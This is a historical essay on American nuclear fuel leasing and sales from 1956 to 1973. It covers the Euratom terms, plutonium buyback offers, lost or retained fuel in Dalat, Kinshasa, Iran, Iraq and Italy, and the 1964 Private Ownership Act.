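Eisenhower approved new terms for supplying fuel on 16 November 1956, and the White House announced them two days later. They were meant mainly for power companies, which, before borrowing money to build a plant, had to know what fuel would cost and whether they could get it. Foreign customers would pay the same prices as American ones. The AEC would consider extending agreements beyond the existing ten years and would commit itself to supplying specified quantities, based on a plant's estimated needs. When a plant's fuel was reprocessed, the customer would receive credit for the U-235 recovered.

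The AEC also offered to buy, until 30 June 1963, all the plutonium that foreign reactors produced from American fuel, at $12 a gram for plutonium metal. It offered $15 a gram for uranium-233, a weapons-usable isotope that reactors make from thorium. If the material arrived in another form, the AEC would deduct the cost of converting it. The offer was not a guarantee, because the AEC had to make its purchases year by year with money that Congress appropriated. It planned to ask Congress for authority to guarantee prices for up to seven years, as it already could for American reactor operators.

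The United States promised to use the purchased material only for peaceful purposes. This promise was hard to keep because a reprocessing plant might mix foreign plutonium with American plutonium, some of which was going into weapons. If that happened, the Atomic Energy Commission would reserve an equal amount of American material for peaceful use. Foreign power companies could then sell their plutonium without adding to the American weapons stockpile.

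The offer to buy plutonium, like a lease, was a way for the United States to obtain the plutonium in spent fuel. As the owner of leased fuel, the AEC could demand it back with the plutonium still inside. Once it had sold the fuel, it could no longer demand it back, but it could offer to buy the plutonium. At $12,000 a kilogram, a power company with no use for plutonium would do better to sell it than to pay for guarded storage.

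But a buyer could refuse the AEC's offer for its plutonium, whereas a lessee had to return its fuel. Six kilograms of plutonium, enough for a bomb like the one used on Nagasaki, would have fetched $72,000. A government that wanted a weapon would hardly have sold the material for that sum. The offer could reduce the stocks that power companies built up because they had no better use for the plutonium. To restrain a government, the United States had to rely on the promise of peaceful use, inspections and its control over where the fuel was reprocessed.

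Even a purely commercial owner might decline to give up its plutonium. The AEC had based the $12 price on what plutonium would be worth as reactor fuel once someone had developed a practical way to use it, so the price included no premium for parting with it. The AEC was also paying for research at its Hanford site on recycling plutonium in power reactors. If that work succeeded, power companies would have a good reason to keep their plutonium and use it as fuel.

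Eisenhower said the new terms would allow closer estimates of fuel costs and make nuclear power easier to finance. He did not describe the offer as a safeguard. As with the use charge on leased uranium, the AEC had adopted a commercial term that also happened to help with control.

### Uranium on credit for Euratom

Euratom began on 1 January 1958, and the United States signed its agreement with the new organization that November. The plan was to build American-designed power plants with a total capacity of a million kilowatts by the end of 1963, though up to two of the reactors could take until the end of 1965. The United States would lend up to $135 million of the estimated $350 million construction cost.

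The United States would also supply Euratom with up to 30,000 kilograms of U-235, five thousand times the usual limit for a research agreement. Uranium that Euratom returned to the United States, or passed to another country with American approval, did not count against this total, so returning fuel allowed Euratom to receive more, as with the research leases.

The legislation, now in the US Code's *Authorization for sale or lease of uranium and plutonium*, allowed the AEC to sell or lease the material. The agreement provided for sale, and under its founding treaty Euratom kept title to what it bought. Payment for the first 9,000 kilograms, for the reactors' initial inventory, would be deferred, according to a 1958 progress report circulated with an earlier *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. At the AEC's price of $11 per gram of U-235 in uranium enriched to 2 percent, that inventory would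 have cost $99 million. Deferred payment gave the power companies one of the main advantages of a lease, since they did not have to pay for the fuel before the plants earned anything.

To secure the debt, Congress required the United States to obtain "the equivalent of a first lien" on any material it sold without full payment, according to the US Code's *Euratom Cooperation*. A first lien gives a creditor a claim on particular property until the debtor pays, ahead of other creditors' claims. If Euratom defaulted, it had to return enough enriched uranium to cover the default. It also could not give anyone else rights over the uranium that would interfere with its return.

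The law used the word "equivalent" because no form of security in Euratom's member states corresponded exactly to an American lien. In a letter printed by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Walton Butterworth, the American ambassador to the European Communities, told Euratom that each reactor's contract would have to spell out the American right to repossess the fuel.

This right resembled the AEC's title under a lease, since both allowed the United States to reclaim uranium in foreign custody. But the lien secured only the debt. If Euratom paid on time but misused the uranium, the lien gave the United States no right to take it back, and the lien ended once Euratom paid in full. It also covered only the uranium sold, not the plutonium that would later form in it. In February 1959 the United States offered deferred payment to other countries as well, for plants with a combined capacity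 of up to 500,000 kilowatts.

The agreement's terms on spent fuel were looser than those of the research leases. The AEC was willing to reprocess Euratom's fuel at American domestic prices, but only while it offered the same service to its licensees at home. It could withdraw on twelve months' notice and expected to do so once commercial plants could do the work at reasonable prices. Unless the two sides agreed otherwise, the recovered uranium and plutonium would go back to Euratom.

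Euratom could keep as much plutonium as it needed for peaceful purposes. It had to put any special nuclear material it was not using into safeguarded storage. The IAEA had the first option to buy any surplus plutonium, and the United States had the second. The American commitment to buy a reactor's plutonium lasted for at most ten years of operation, and for most reactors it would end no later than 31 December 1973. Under these terms, shipping spent fuel to an American plant would delay the growth of a European plutonium stock but not prevent it.

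The United States also agreed to help Euratom learn how to reprocess fuel. The agreement promised technical advice on designing and building any reprocessing plants Euratom decided to have. The United States also planned to help twelve European countries with Eurochemic, a $12 million pilot reprocessing plant at Mol in Belgium. American officials knew such plants were hard to supervise. The 1959 report that Lay circulated said periodic visits and audits would probably be enough for facilities opening in the next year or two, but chemical processing plants might require resident inspectors. The government accepted the greater risk because Euratom's members were close allies, most of the uranium was of low enrichment, and Euratom had promised to run an inspection system on agreed principles.

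Within a few years, the AEC was also due to send plutonium to Euratom. Congress had originally authorized it to supply one kilogram, but raised the limit to 9 kilograms in 1961, 500 in 1964 and 1,500 in 1967. The 1967 limit was more than a third of the amount that the AEC had been authorized to buy from Euratom's reactors.

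## When the holder kept, lost or seized the fuel

Fuel could go back only if the holder knew where it was and agreed to ship it, and if the supplier agreed to take it. At least one of these conditions was not met in South Vietnam, the Congo, Iran, Iraq and Italy. The United States still owned some of this fuel and had sold some, so comparing the cases gives an idea of how much ownership mattered.

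### The wrong canister from Dalat

The research reactor at Dalat in South Vietnam was a TRIGA, a small American design. It ran from 1963 to 1968, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Vietnam to return spent fuel of research reactor in Dalat to Russia* (2012). The AEC still generally leased research fuel when the reactor opened, so the uranium was probably American property. The United States had also sent South Vietnam a small amount of plutonium in 1962.

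In the spring of 1975, with Communist forces close to victory, the reactor's director went to the American embassy in Saigon and reminded officials that the site still held plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The news caused panic, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *DOE reveals Vietnam plutonium mistake* (1997), and the embassy asked for volunteers to fetch the material. Two scientists, Wally Hendrickson and John Horan, flew to Dalat at Easter and spent two days packing it. They left on a plane full of refugees a few hours before the town fell.

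They believed that one of their canisters held 80 grams of plutonium, about one seventy-fifth of the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. In 1979 a security official at the Department of Energy, which had inherited much of the AEC's work, discovered that the label was wrong. The canister held the decayed remains of polonium, another radioactive element, and the plutonium had stayed in Vietnam. The US government classified the documents and told Vietnam and the IAEA only when it declassified them almost two decades later. By January 1997 investigators thought they had found the plutonium, still at Dalat.

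The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that all of the reactor fuel had left by 1975. The operation depended on a director who wanted the material gone, an airfield that was still open and two people willing to take the risk. American title had little to do with it; a few days later, the United States would have had only a legal claim against a government with no reason to honor it. The plutonium stayed behind because American records did not match what was on the shelf.

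### The missing rods in Kinshasa

In December 1958, Belgium, the colonial power, bought about 10 kilograms of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent from the United States to fuel the first reactor in Kinshasa (then called Leopoldville). When the Congo became independent in 1960, Belgium owned fuel in a country it no longer governed. United Nations and Congolese guards protected the reactor during the fighting that followed.

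The ownership problem took two years to settle. Under the *Agreement for the transfer of title to enriched uranium* (United Nations, 1963), signed in June 1962, Belgium gave the fuel to the IAEA, which immediately passed title to the Congo. The United States approved the gift on the understanding that the IAEA and the Congo would make an agreement covering the fuel and the reactor. That agreement brought IAEA inspections. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1962) records an AEC official telling Congress that the "anomaly of the Congo situation" had been resolved. The AEC was also selling the Congo up to a kilogram of additional fuel through the IAEA.

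In 1971 the Congo ordered another 14.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent for a larger reactor, again through the IAEA. The contract, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance* (1971), capped the price at about $2.22 a gram, or about $32,000 in total. The missing rods probably came from this supply.

Two fresh fuel rods disappeared in the mid-1970s. The IAEA knew but did not make the loss public. In 1998 Italian officials recovered one of the rods from criminals in an undercover operation. The agency confirmed the loss of the second only when Voice of America asked about it. The research center in Kinshasa called the report of a second missing rod "absurd", but an American embassy cable published by the news site Scoop listed 138 rods of the original 140. The cable gave 1998 as the date of the theft, probably because its writer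 confused the theft with the recovery in Italy. Voice of America reported that the reactor's director had suggested to reporters that his predecessor might have lent out the keys.

Fresh fuel is easier to steal than spent fuel because it gives off little radiation. Each rod in the Congo's first reactor held only about 180 grams of uranium, including some 36 grams of U-235. If the missing rods were similar, each was worth about $400 at the 1971 price, and a lessee could have settled the loss by paying that amount. An IAEA spokesman said one rod would be essentially useless in a nuclear explosive.

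The IAEA's accounts showed that the rods were missing but did not help anyone find them. The United States might not have learned of the loss from the agency. The IAEA treats its inspection results as confidential and does not share them with member states unless the parties agree, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. IAEA inspectors also do not record which material is subject to American terms.

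American officials eventually learned of a 1970s theft of two low-enriched fuel rods from a foreign facility, which they told GAO was the last theft of American nuclear material from such a facility. GAO did not name the country, but the details match Kinshasa. The officials said the absence of later thefts was the best evidence that American security visits were working. Yet in 1990 the Kinshasa facility was still well below the IAEA's security guidelines, and it still held other American fuel.

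### What the United States could locate

In 1992 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's licensing work, to report within 90 days where exported highly enriched uranium was and how its holders had used it. GAO found that by January 1993 the NRC had verified the location of 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms abroad, or less than 7 percent.

The other 93 percent was not necessarily missing. The NRC's estimates matched those of its foreign partners in 22 cases and disagreed in 6, and in 8 cases the partner did not reply in time. The matching estimates covered so little of the uranium that the unverified material was evidently concentrated in a few large stocks. The NRC thought a thorough check could take several more months, if Euratom agreed to participate. It never published one, and in 2011 GAO found no sign that anyone had tried again.

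The government's database recorded exports well, but the officials who ran it said nobody should use it to estimate what fuel was still abroad. The database did not show which facility held the fuel, or whether a reactor had used it or a plant had reprocessed it. GAO had reported this weakness in 1982.

Nearly all of the 27 agreements for cooperation in force in 2011 required the partner to report its inventory if the United States asked, or to let the IAEA do so. But the United States compared accounts every year with only five partners, and only one of these gave figures for each facility. In 2010 the annual report for Japan was 69 pages long, and the one for Euratom, which by then covered 27 countries, was one page.

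Department of Energy officials said more detailed exchanges would be a burden because they would have to be mutual. Australia, for example, would need to report on a few facilities with American material, while the United States would need to report on hundreds with Australian material. The burden is real, but Australia compared accounts with all its partners every year and told its parliament where its material was.

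American officials also had limited knowledge of how well other countries guarded the fuel. None of the agreements gave them a specific right to check, so they visited when the other government allowed it. Between 1994 and 2010 they made 55 visits. The sites met the IAEA's guidelines on 27 visits (49 percent) and failed to meet them on 21 (38 percent). For the other seven, the team could not assess the site or the records were missing.

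The visits also missed many of the most important sites. The agencies aimed to visit every country with a large quantity of American weapons-usable material at least once every five years. For fresh highly enriched uranium, the threshold was 5 kilograms of U-235. GAO estimated that, since 1987, the agencies had kept to this schedule in two countries and missed it in 21. It identified 12 facilities that had received such quantities but had never been visited, and another four that still held them. After failed inspections, American teams took at least five years to return in 13 of 21 cases. In three others, the government removed the vulnerable material within five years.

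The agencies generally rejected GAO's recommendations. They thought annual comparisons with every partner were unnecessary and relied on IAEA inspections and each country's own interest in guarding its material. GAO noted in a later report that the agencies still had not made an inventory of American plutonium abroad, and that they called such an inventory impractical and unwarranted. GAO also found 11 foreign sites, together holding more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium, that no security team had visited in over 20 years (Bradley and Tabirian 2015, *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material*). The Department of Energy cited political obstacles, including difficulty getting access.

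### Iran and Iraq

In Iran and Iraq, the suppliers knew where the fuel was. What they lacked was a government willing to give it up.

The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in Tehran and 5.58 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1967, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*. The United States, Iran and the IAEA were parties to the fuel contract, which the United Nations lists as a contract for the "transfer" of enriched uranium and plutonium. Iran had probably bought the uranium, because the AEC was mostly selling research fuel by then and its contracts to sell fuel to the Congo also used the term "transfer".

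After the 1979 revolution, the United States had no friendly government to deal with in Iran and no further supplies to offer. The American fuel stayed in Iran. In 1987 an Argentine organization converted Iran's reactor to low-enriched uranium, and the IAEA's *Additional Supply Agreement* of December 1988 provided for fuel from Argentina, which eventually supplied 115.8 kilograms. Iran could therefore keep the reactor running without returning the American fuel or accepting new American terms.

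Between 1988 and 1992, Iran also carried out undeclared reprocessing experiments on fuel pellets that it had irradiated in the reactor. American return requirements were meant to prevent reprocessing, but sending back the original American fuel would not have prevented these experiments, because Iran could put other uranium into the reactor. By 2011 the United States had removed highly enriched uranium from 24 countries and territories, but not from Iran.

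Iraq came closer to using its fuel in a weapon. France and the Soviet Union had supplied highly enriched fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq had bought the reactors and had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors checked the fuel about every six months.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash program to extract the uranium and make a bomb. It planned to do much of the work between inspections, so that the IAEA would discover the diversion too late to stop it. Bombing by the American-led coalition in January 1991 interrupted the project before Iraq had extracted the uranium. After its defeat, Iraq accepted a United Nations Security Council resolution under which the IAEA accounted for the fuel and shipped it out of the country, finishing in early 1994.

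The Iraqi case is a serious problem for any system based mainly on inspection. The IAEA knew what fuel Iraq had and where it was, but the fuel was so highly enriched that Iraq could have turned it into weapons material much faster than low-enriched fuel. More frequent inspections would have helped, as would supplying less fuel or fuel of lower enrichment. If France or the Soviet Union had kept title to the fuel, it would have made no obvious difference to a government that was willing to break its treaty obligations and had just annexed a neighbor.

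### The American fuel that stayed in Italy

The United States sent Italy fuel containing thorium and uranium from a reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, because both governments wanted to learn whether they could recover the uranium and reuse it. Under the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Contract for Chemical Processing and Fabrication Services* (1965), the AEC would ship up to the reactor's full first load of 148 fuel assemblies, in three lots. Italy's nuclear agency would reprocess them at a new pilot plant, make the recovered material into new assemblies and send these back. The AEC would pay $365,000 for each finished lot.

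The AEC owned the reactor and its fuel, and it leased the fuel to Euratom, which made it available to the Italian agency. The contract required the Italians to deliver the recovered material to a place in the United States chosen by the AEC. Italy would pay for transport as far as an American port.

The plan was already behind schedule when the two sides signed it. They expected the Italian plant to be ready in time to remake only the first third of the fuel, so the contract allowed the AEC to take back the rest in another form. The reactor for which the AEC had wanted the new assemblies then closed permanently in 1968. Italy received 84 of the old assemblies at its Trisaia site in the south and processed 20 of them. The other 64 stayed there.

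The contract allowed either side to end it if the reactor closed or the Italian plant did not operate, and the AEC would then specify the form in which Italy had to return the material. But neither side was liable for failures beyond its reasonable control "in the light of the party's overall nuclear programs". This wording made it easier for either government to excuse a failure by citing a change of plans. The contract set no date by which the AEC had to accept the fuel.

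The United States also had little reason to ask for the fuel back. Taking the assemblies would have meant paying to store or process radioactive thorium fuel that no longer had a reactor. Later American return programs were also poorly suited to the fuel. GAO reports that the program running in 2011 was originally authorized to take highly enriched fuel in only two forms, aluminum-based fuel and TRIGA rods, whereas the Elk River fuel consisted of thorium and uranium oxide pellets in steel tubes.

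Other holders faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. Officials told GAO that about 12,400 kilograms of the exported highly enriched uranium was not eligible for return. More than 10,000 kilograms of it was in Germany, France and Japan, in unusual fuels that the United States had no approved way to store or dispose of. Officials considered the material well protected, and some of the remainder was still in use. But a foreign operator could not simply send such fuel back, whatever its original contract said.

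In these circumstances, ownership can become a burden to the supplier, because a lessee can argue more easily than a buyer that the waste belongs to the supplier. American title to the Elk River fuel gave Italy a better reason to expect the United States to collect it, but no way to compel collection.

### Whether title matters without custody

These cases suggest that legal ownership does little to get fuel back once another country has it. Volunteers with an aircraft removed the material from Dalat, police found one of the Congolese rods, and the IAEA could take Iraq's fuel because Iraq had lost a war. None of these recoveries depended on who owned the material. The United States owned the Elk River fuel, but most of what reached Italy stayed there.

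A supplier can also keep many of an owner's powers after a sale. The United States sold the Congo's first fuel to Belgium in 1958, but four years later Belgium still sought US approval before giving the fuel away. Although the United States no longer owned any of the uranium, it used the opportunity to bring the reactor under IAEA inspection.

Defenders of leasing could reply that a lease gives the supplier a much simpler legal claim. When a lease expires, the owner can ask for its fuel back without accusing the holder of anything, whereas a supplier that sold the fuel usually has to show that something has gone wrong. American agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons must now include a right to demand material back, but it applies only if the country explodes a nuclear device or ends or repudiates its IAEA safeguards agreement. As of 2011, the United States had never used this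 right. An expired lease would have entitled it to Iran's fuel without any such event, although Iran would probably have refused to return it.

A legal claim is more useful when the fuel turns up in a third country that respects the claim. If the rod recovered in Italy had been on lease, the United States could have asked the Italian government to return its property. But the Congo had bought the fuel, so the claim belonged to the Congo, which had failed to guard the rod. This advantage of leasing also depends on the terms of the lease. Under Japan's 1970 lease, the United States lost title to missing fuel once Japan had paid for it.

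Ownership also gives the supplier a reason to inspect. The same Japanese lease gave the AEC broad rights to visit and audit, but the 27 agreements that GAO reviewed did not give American officials a specific right to check whether a partner was guarding the fuel properly. When an American team found many security problems at one research reactor in the early 2000s, the site supervisor objected that security was a matter of national sovereignty. That objection would have been harder to make to the fuel's owner. However, a supplier could put the same inspection rights in a contract of sale, so this supports negotiating good terms more than it supports keeping title.

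The best argument for leasing may be that it made the supplier keep accounts. The AEC had to know how much fuel the holder had to bill the use charge correctly. After a sale, the supplier no longer needed this figure to get paid. By 2011, U.S. officials said that no law or policy required them to track U.S. nuclear material at foreign facilities. Regular billing would probably have prevented some of the gaps that GAO found, but it would not have caught the mislabeled canister at Dalat, because finding that error required opening the canister.

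## Why leasing gave way to sale

To lease fuel, the AEC had to buy uranium, enrich it and keep owning it while someone else's reactor used it. This cost little while reactors were few and small. By the early 1960s, power companies were planning plants that would each hold many tons of enriched uranium, and the AEC expected to have billions of dollars invested in their fuel. In August 1964 Congress ended compulsory government ownership and gave American power companies almost nine years to buy the fuel they were leasing. Foreign users also moved from leasing to buying, though no American law required them to, and they did so years earlier for power reactors than for research reactors.

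### The Act of 1964

The AEC proposed the change to Congress in March 1963. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held two rounds of hearings, which it published as *Private ownership of special nuclear materials* (1963) and *Private ownership of special nuclear materials, 1964* (1964). President Lyndon Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) on 26 August 1964.

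The Act repealed section 52 of the 1954 law, the compulsory ownership rule, and removed from every licence the condition that reserved title to the United States. Congress gave up only the title that the government held "solely by virtue of" section 52 (text reprinted in Udell 1976, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments*). Uranium that the AEC had bought, enriched and leased out therefore remained AEC property until somebody paid for it. But an American company with a licence could now own enriched uranium or plutonium.

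Congress phased out leases to power companies in stages. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could begin enriching customers' own uranium after 31 December 1968. It could not supply power reactors under new leases after 31 December 1970, and existing leases had to end by 30 June 1973. Power companies had to buy or return their leased fuel by that date, according to the AEC's annual report for 1964.

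The AEC's summary said that after 1970 power companies could obtain fuel either by buying it or by having their own uranium enriched, but the Act mentioned only buying. The U.S. Congress (1967) added enrichment to that provision three years later.

The deadlines of 1970 and 1973 applied only to the operators of American power reactors. The AEC could still lease fuel to a university, and the Act listed "sale, lease, lease with option to buy, or grant" as ways of supplying American users. Foreign users came under section 54 of the 1954 law, which had never required the AEC to keep title. The AEC had been offering to sell fuel for foreign power reactors since November 1956, so for nearly eight years a foreign power company could own American enriched uranium while an American company could not.

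### Enriching the customer's own uranium

Toll enrichment, in which the AEC enriched customers' own uranium for a fee, did more than any other part of the Act to make leasing obsolete.

Suppose a power company needed one kilogram of uranium enriched to 2.6 percent U-235, about the average for a power reactor. Natural uranium contains 0.71 percent U-235, and an enrichment plant might leave 0.2 percent in the depleted uranium it discards. The U-235 concentration of the enriched uranium is then 2.4 percentage points higher than that of the depleted uranium, and the concentration of natural uranium is 0.51 points higher. The company would therefore have to supply about 4.7 kilograms of natural uranium (2.4 divided by 0.51).

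The AEC charged for enrichment in separative work units, which measure how much isotope separation a job requires. This job would take about 3.4 units. At the $26 a unit that the AEC set in September 1967, the company would pay about $90, on top of what it had paid a mine for the natural uranium.

Under a lease, the AEC owned the uranium before enriching it and kept title afterwards. Under toll enrichment, the customer already owned the uranium when it reached the plant, so to lease the finished fuel to that customer, the AEC would first have had to buy the uranium, which was the expense it was trying to avoid. The AEC also lost any claim, as owner of the fuel, to the plutonium that later formed in it.

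The AEC still held the uranium during enrichment and could attach conditions before handing it over. The Act allowed toll enrichment for foreign customers only under an agreement for cooperation and only while that agreement lasted. The customer's government therefore made the same promises about peaceful use, safeguards and transfers as it would have for leased fuel. The AEC also had to charge foreign customers at least as much as American ones, and could serve them only while it offered comparable services in the United States.

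The first toll customer for power-reactor fuel was a Swedish company. It signed with the AEC on 22 June 1967, for up to 30 years, according to the newspaper report *AEC Signs Enrichment Contract*. The first American contract, with the mining company Kerr-McGee, followed. It ran for five years and covered about 114 tons of enriched uranium for a power plant at Fort Calhoun, Nebraska, at an estimated cost of $9.4 million. Enrichment under both contracts could not begin until 1969, but a company planning a reactor needed to know several years ahead how it would get its fuel.

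### From lease to sale abroad

The agreement for India's Tarapur power station, near Bombay, shows that the AEC had already moved from leasing toward sale before the Act. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1963 that the United States would commit itself to sell, and India to buy, the enriched uranium that the 380-megawatt station needed for 25 years, up to a ceiling. He said this was the first agreement under a new policy of assuring foreign operators a long-term supply. The United States was also lending India up to $80 million to build the station.

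The change came more slowly for research reactors. Israel's 1955 agreement allowed only leasing of enriched uranium, so the AEC needed new terms before it could sell fuel to a country with that kind of agreement. The AEC was revising many agreements at the time. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearings in 1963 and 1964 covered amendments with Belgium, Japan, Greece, Thailand, Argentina and Iran, among others, and a proposed agreement with Israel came before the committee in 1965.

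Leasing continued during these years. Japan signed another lease on 30 October 1964, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database, two months after Johnson signed the Act. Uruguay signed its lease in September 1965. Japan's lease of September 1970 ran only to the end of December, which was also the deadline for new leases to American power companies. Congress had not applied that deadline to Japan, so the AEC was evidently reconsidering its foreign leases to bring them into line with the domestic rules.

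The sums at stake for a research reactor were small. Uruguay could lease its fuel for about $1,700 a year or buy it for about $35,800, so the use charge would have taken 21 years to equal the purchase price. A government short of money had some reason to lease. But the AEC had to keep accounts, arrange measurements and send bills for that $1,700, and once it had a system for selling fuel, it had less reason to run a separate leasing system for small customers.

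Power fuel involved far larger quantities. Congress set Euratom's first ceiling at 30,000 kilograms of U-235 in 1958. It raised the ceiling to 70,000 on 1 August 1964, in a separate law from the Private Ownership Act, and to 215,000 on 14 December 1967. The 1967 law let the AEC supply any part of this amount by toll enrichment "in lieu of sale or lease". By June 1973, the AEC had committed about 195,000 kilograms under contract.

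In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Proposed Amendment to Euratom Cooperation Act of 1958* (1973), John Flaherty, an AEC official, asked for another increase and proposed replacing the ceiling for power fuel with a limit on the capacity of the reactors it could supply. Euratom would be allowed enough fuel for 35,000 megawatts of power plants, plus 25,000 kilograms of U-235 for other purposes. Flaherty estimated the total at about 583,000 kilograms. Congress passed the amendment that August.

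The AEC now counted against a ceiling only the U-235 that it had added by enrichment. Flaherty gave the example of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, which he said would use 815,000 kilograms of uranium over 30 years, enriched to about 2.6 percent on average. That fuel would contain about 21,200 kilograms of U-235, but the AEC would count only 15,500 kilograms. It left out the U-235 that the same weight of natural uranium would have contained, about 5,700 kilograms, or more than a quarter of the total.

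The Euratom ceiling limited how much enrichment the AEC could provide over the life of the agreement, whereas the 6-kilogram limit in the early research agreements restricted how much leased U-235 a country could hold at once. Flaherty said that one advantage of counting in megawatts was less record-keeping inside the AEC, which would still have the data it needed for safeguards. He also explained that, unlike the Tarapur agreement, new agreements did not commit the United States to supply anything. The United States now made that commitment only in individual enrichment contracts.

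### Buying back uranium and plutonium

The 1964 Act allowed the AEC, when it sold fuel abroad, to agree to buy back any uranium the reactor did not consume, including uranium left in spent fuel. The AEC could pay no more than its own current price for comparable uranium. A country that leased fuel had to return it, while a country that bought fuel owned it and could return it if both sides had agreed to the repurchase.

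The Act also set an end date for the plutonium purchases that Eisenhower had offered to foreign reactor operators, originally only until June 1963. It required the AEC to guarantee a price for plutonium that American power reactor operators delivered before 1 January 1971. The AEC could also agree to buy plutonium that foreign reactors had made from American fuel, whether leased or sold, but only at the domestic price and only while the domestic guarantee lasted. The general authority to buy foreign plutonium therefore expired at the end of 1970. The separate commitment to the first Euratom power plants could, on paper, continue until the end of 1973.

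The AEC no longer had much need to buy plutonium from abroad, because it was cutting its own production. President Johnson announced the cut in January 1964, and the AEC chose four of its 14 plutonium-producing reactors for closure.

The AEC also still expected power companies to use plutonium as fuel, in which case they would not need the government to buy it. Congress capped the guaranteed price at the AEC's estimate of plutonium's value as fuel. *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (Montange, 1986), a legal history of the government's enrichment business, reproduces a 1974 forecast of enrichment demand that still assumed power companies would reuse their plutonium.

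After 1970 the American government no longer offered to buy foreign companies' plutonium at a guaranteed price, so these companies lost a financial reason to part with it. A company that had separated plutonium from its fuel could store it, use it or look for another customer within the terms of its country's agreement.

As leasing declined, the AEC continued to take back spent research-reactor fuel under a separate arrangement, the Off-Site Fuels Policy, which lapsed much later for reasons connected with nuclear waste. Leasing declined mainly because the U.S. government no longer wanted to finance and own other people's fuel, but it was still willing to collect that fuel once it was spent.

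### Why the government stopped owning fuel

The AEC's clearest motive was cost. Its 1964 report estimated that government-owned fuel for power reactors might have tied up three or four billion dollars by 1980. By comparison, the whole agency's net cost of operations in fiscal year 1964 was $2.7 billion.

The government would not necessarily have lost this money, because the users would have paid for it. At the 4.75 percent a year that Uruguay paid in 1965, fuel worth three to four billion dollars would have brought in $140 million to $190 million a year. But Congress would have had to provide the capital first, and the amount would have grown with every new power plant. Montange writes that the AEC feared an increasingly heavy federal investment in fuel for American and foreign power companies.

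Cost is a much weaker explanation for ending research leases abroad. At $17 a gram, the 286 kilograms of U-235 that the United States had distributed abroad by June 1959 would have been worth only about $4.9 million. These leases probably ended because the AEC had already reorganized its business around sales to much bigger customers.

Industry also wanted a more normal market. In his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), Johnson called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". Industry representatives had testified for the bill alongside the AEC, although owning fuel would cost power companies more than leasing it. The AEC estimated the increase at 0.02 to 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour for most reactors. For a plant the size of Fort Calhoun running at 80 percent of capacity, that would be about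 $630,000 to $1.3 million a year. The AEC expected competition and the new enrichment service to offset the increase during the 1970s.

Uranium mining companies had a more pressing interest. The AEC was the only significant buyer of uranium outside the Communist countries, and its purchase commitments ran out at the end of 1970. New leases to power companies and guaranteed plutonium purchases were due to end on the same day. Under toll enrichment, power companies would buy uranium directly from the mining companies, replacing the government as their customer.

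American mining companies did not want a completely open market, however. They worried that power companies would bring cheaper uranium from Canada or South Africa to be enriched. Dean McGee, the chairman of Kerr-McGee, asked Congress for protection. The AEC offered to refuse foreign uranium intended for American reactors until July 1975, when it expected demand to be high enough for the domestic mines to survive. McGee wanted the restriction written into the law. The State Department warned that this might conflict with American trade policy, but Congress told the AEC to restrict its enrichment service as far as necessary to keep a "viable domestic uranium industry". The AEC's first rules, in 1966, barred foreign uranium for American use altogether.

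Foreign customers could still use foreign uranium. A European company could buy uranium in Canada, have the AEC enrich it and take it home. The United States never owned such uranium, so the AEC had no title to keep.

Some foreign buyers, India above all, also disliked depending on the United States. A lease that needed periodic renewal was poorly suited to a power station meant to run for decades. Montange reports that the AEC thought private ownership would give foreign and domestic power companies greater assurance and so encourage nuclear power. Ramey made a similar argument for the 25-year commitment to Tarapur, telling the committee that an assured supply was important if other nations were to build programs around enriched uranium.

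But buying the fuel removed only part of the dependence. The owner of a reactor that used enriched uranium no longer had to worry that the AEC would end a lease, but still needed new fuel every year or two. Until the 1970s, the United States was the only supplier of enrichment outside the Communist countries. A country that wanted to avoid American enrichment could build a reactor such as the Canadian CANDU, which can run on natural uranium because it uses heavy water.

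In the 1960s, the AEC faced competition from reactors that did not need enriched uranium. In its 1964 report, the AEC said that toll enrichment should encourage nuclear power abroad and the sale of American-designed reactors that used enriched uranium. Better fuel terms could make those reactors more attractive than their competitors. The AEC clearly had export sales in mind, though it did not present the whole Act as a response to this competition.

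Rival enrichment suppliers came too late to explain the Act. At the Euratom hearing on 22 June 1973, eight days before the last leases to American power companies ended, Representative Chet Holifield supplied a Washington Post article from that day about a Soviet offer of uranium to Japan. In April 1974 the AEC wrote to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about a request by General Electric, the American reactor manufacturer, to buy enrichment from the Soviet Union. Two European enrichment groups, Urenco and Eurodif, also began in the early 1970s. These suppliers would have made it harder for the AEC to insist on leasing again, but they were not available to most customers when the AEC gave up leasing.

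Confidence in inspections made selling easier to accept, because American title seemed less necessary if inspectors could check fuel regardless of who owned it. By the end of 1964 the United States had agreed with eleven countries that the IAEA would take over safeguards on American-supplied material. The Tarapur agreement provided for a similar transfer once the IAEA had a suitable system.

The inspection system was still new, though. The IAEA's board had only provisionally approved safeguards for reactors of 100 thermal megawatts and over in June 1963, and its general conference had not yet adopted them when Ramey testified. The United States had been selling fuel for power reactors since before the IAEA existed, so inspections do not explain why the sales began, although they helped officials justify selling much larger quantities.

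### The debate about giving up title

By selling fuel instead of leasing it, the AEC was giving up the right to demand it back at the end of a lease and to refuse permission to blend it. Montange's account of the 1963 and 1964 hearings mentions no witness who objected to losing these controls. The disputes he describes were about foreign uranium and the price of enrichment. However, he was writing about the enrichment business and had no particular reason to look for objections about weapons, so he may have left one out.

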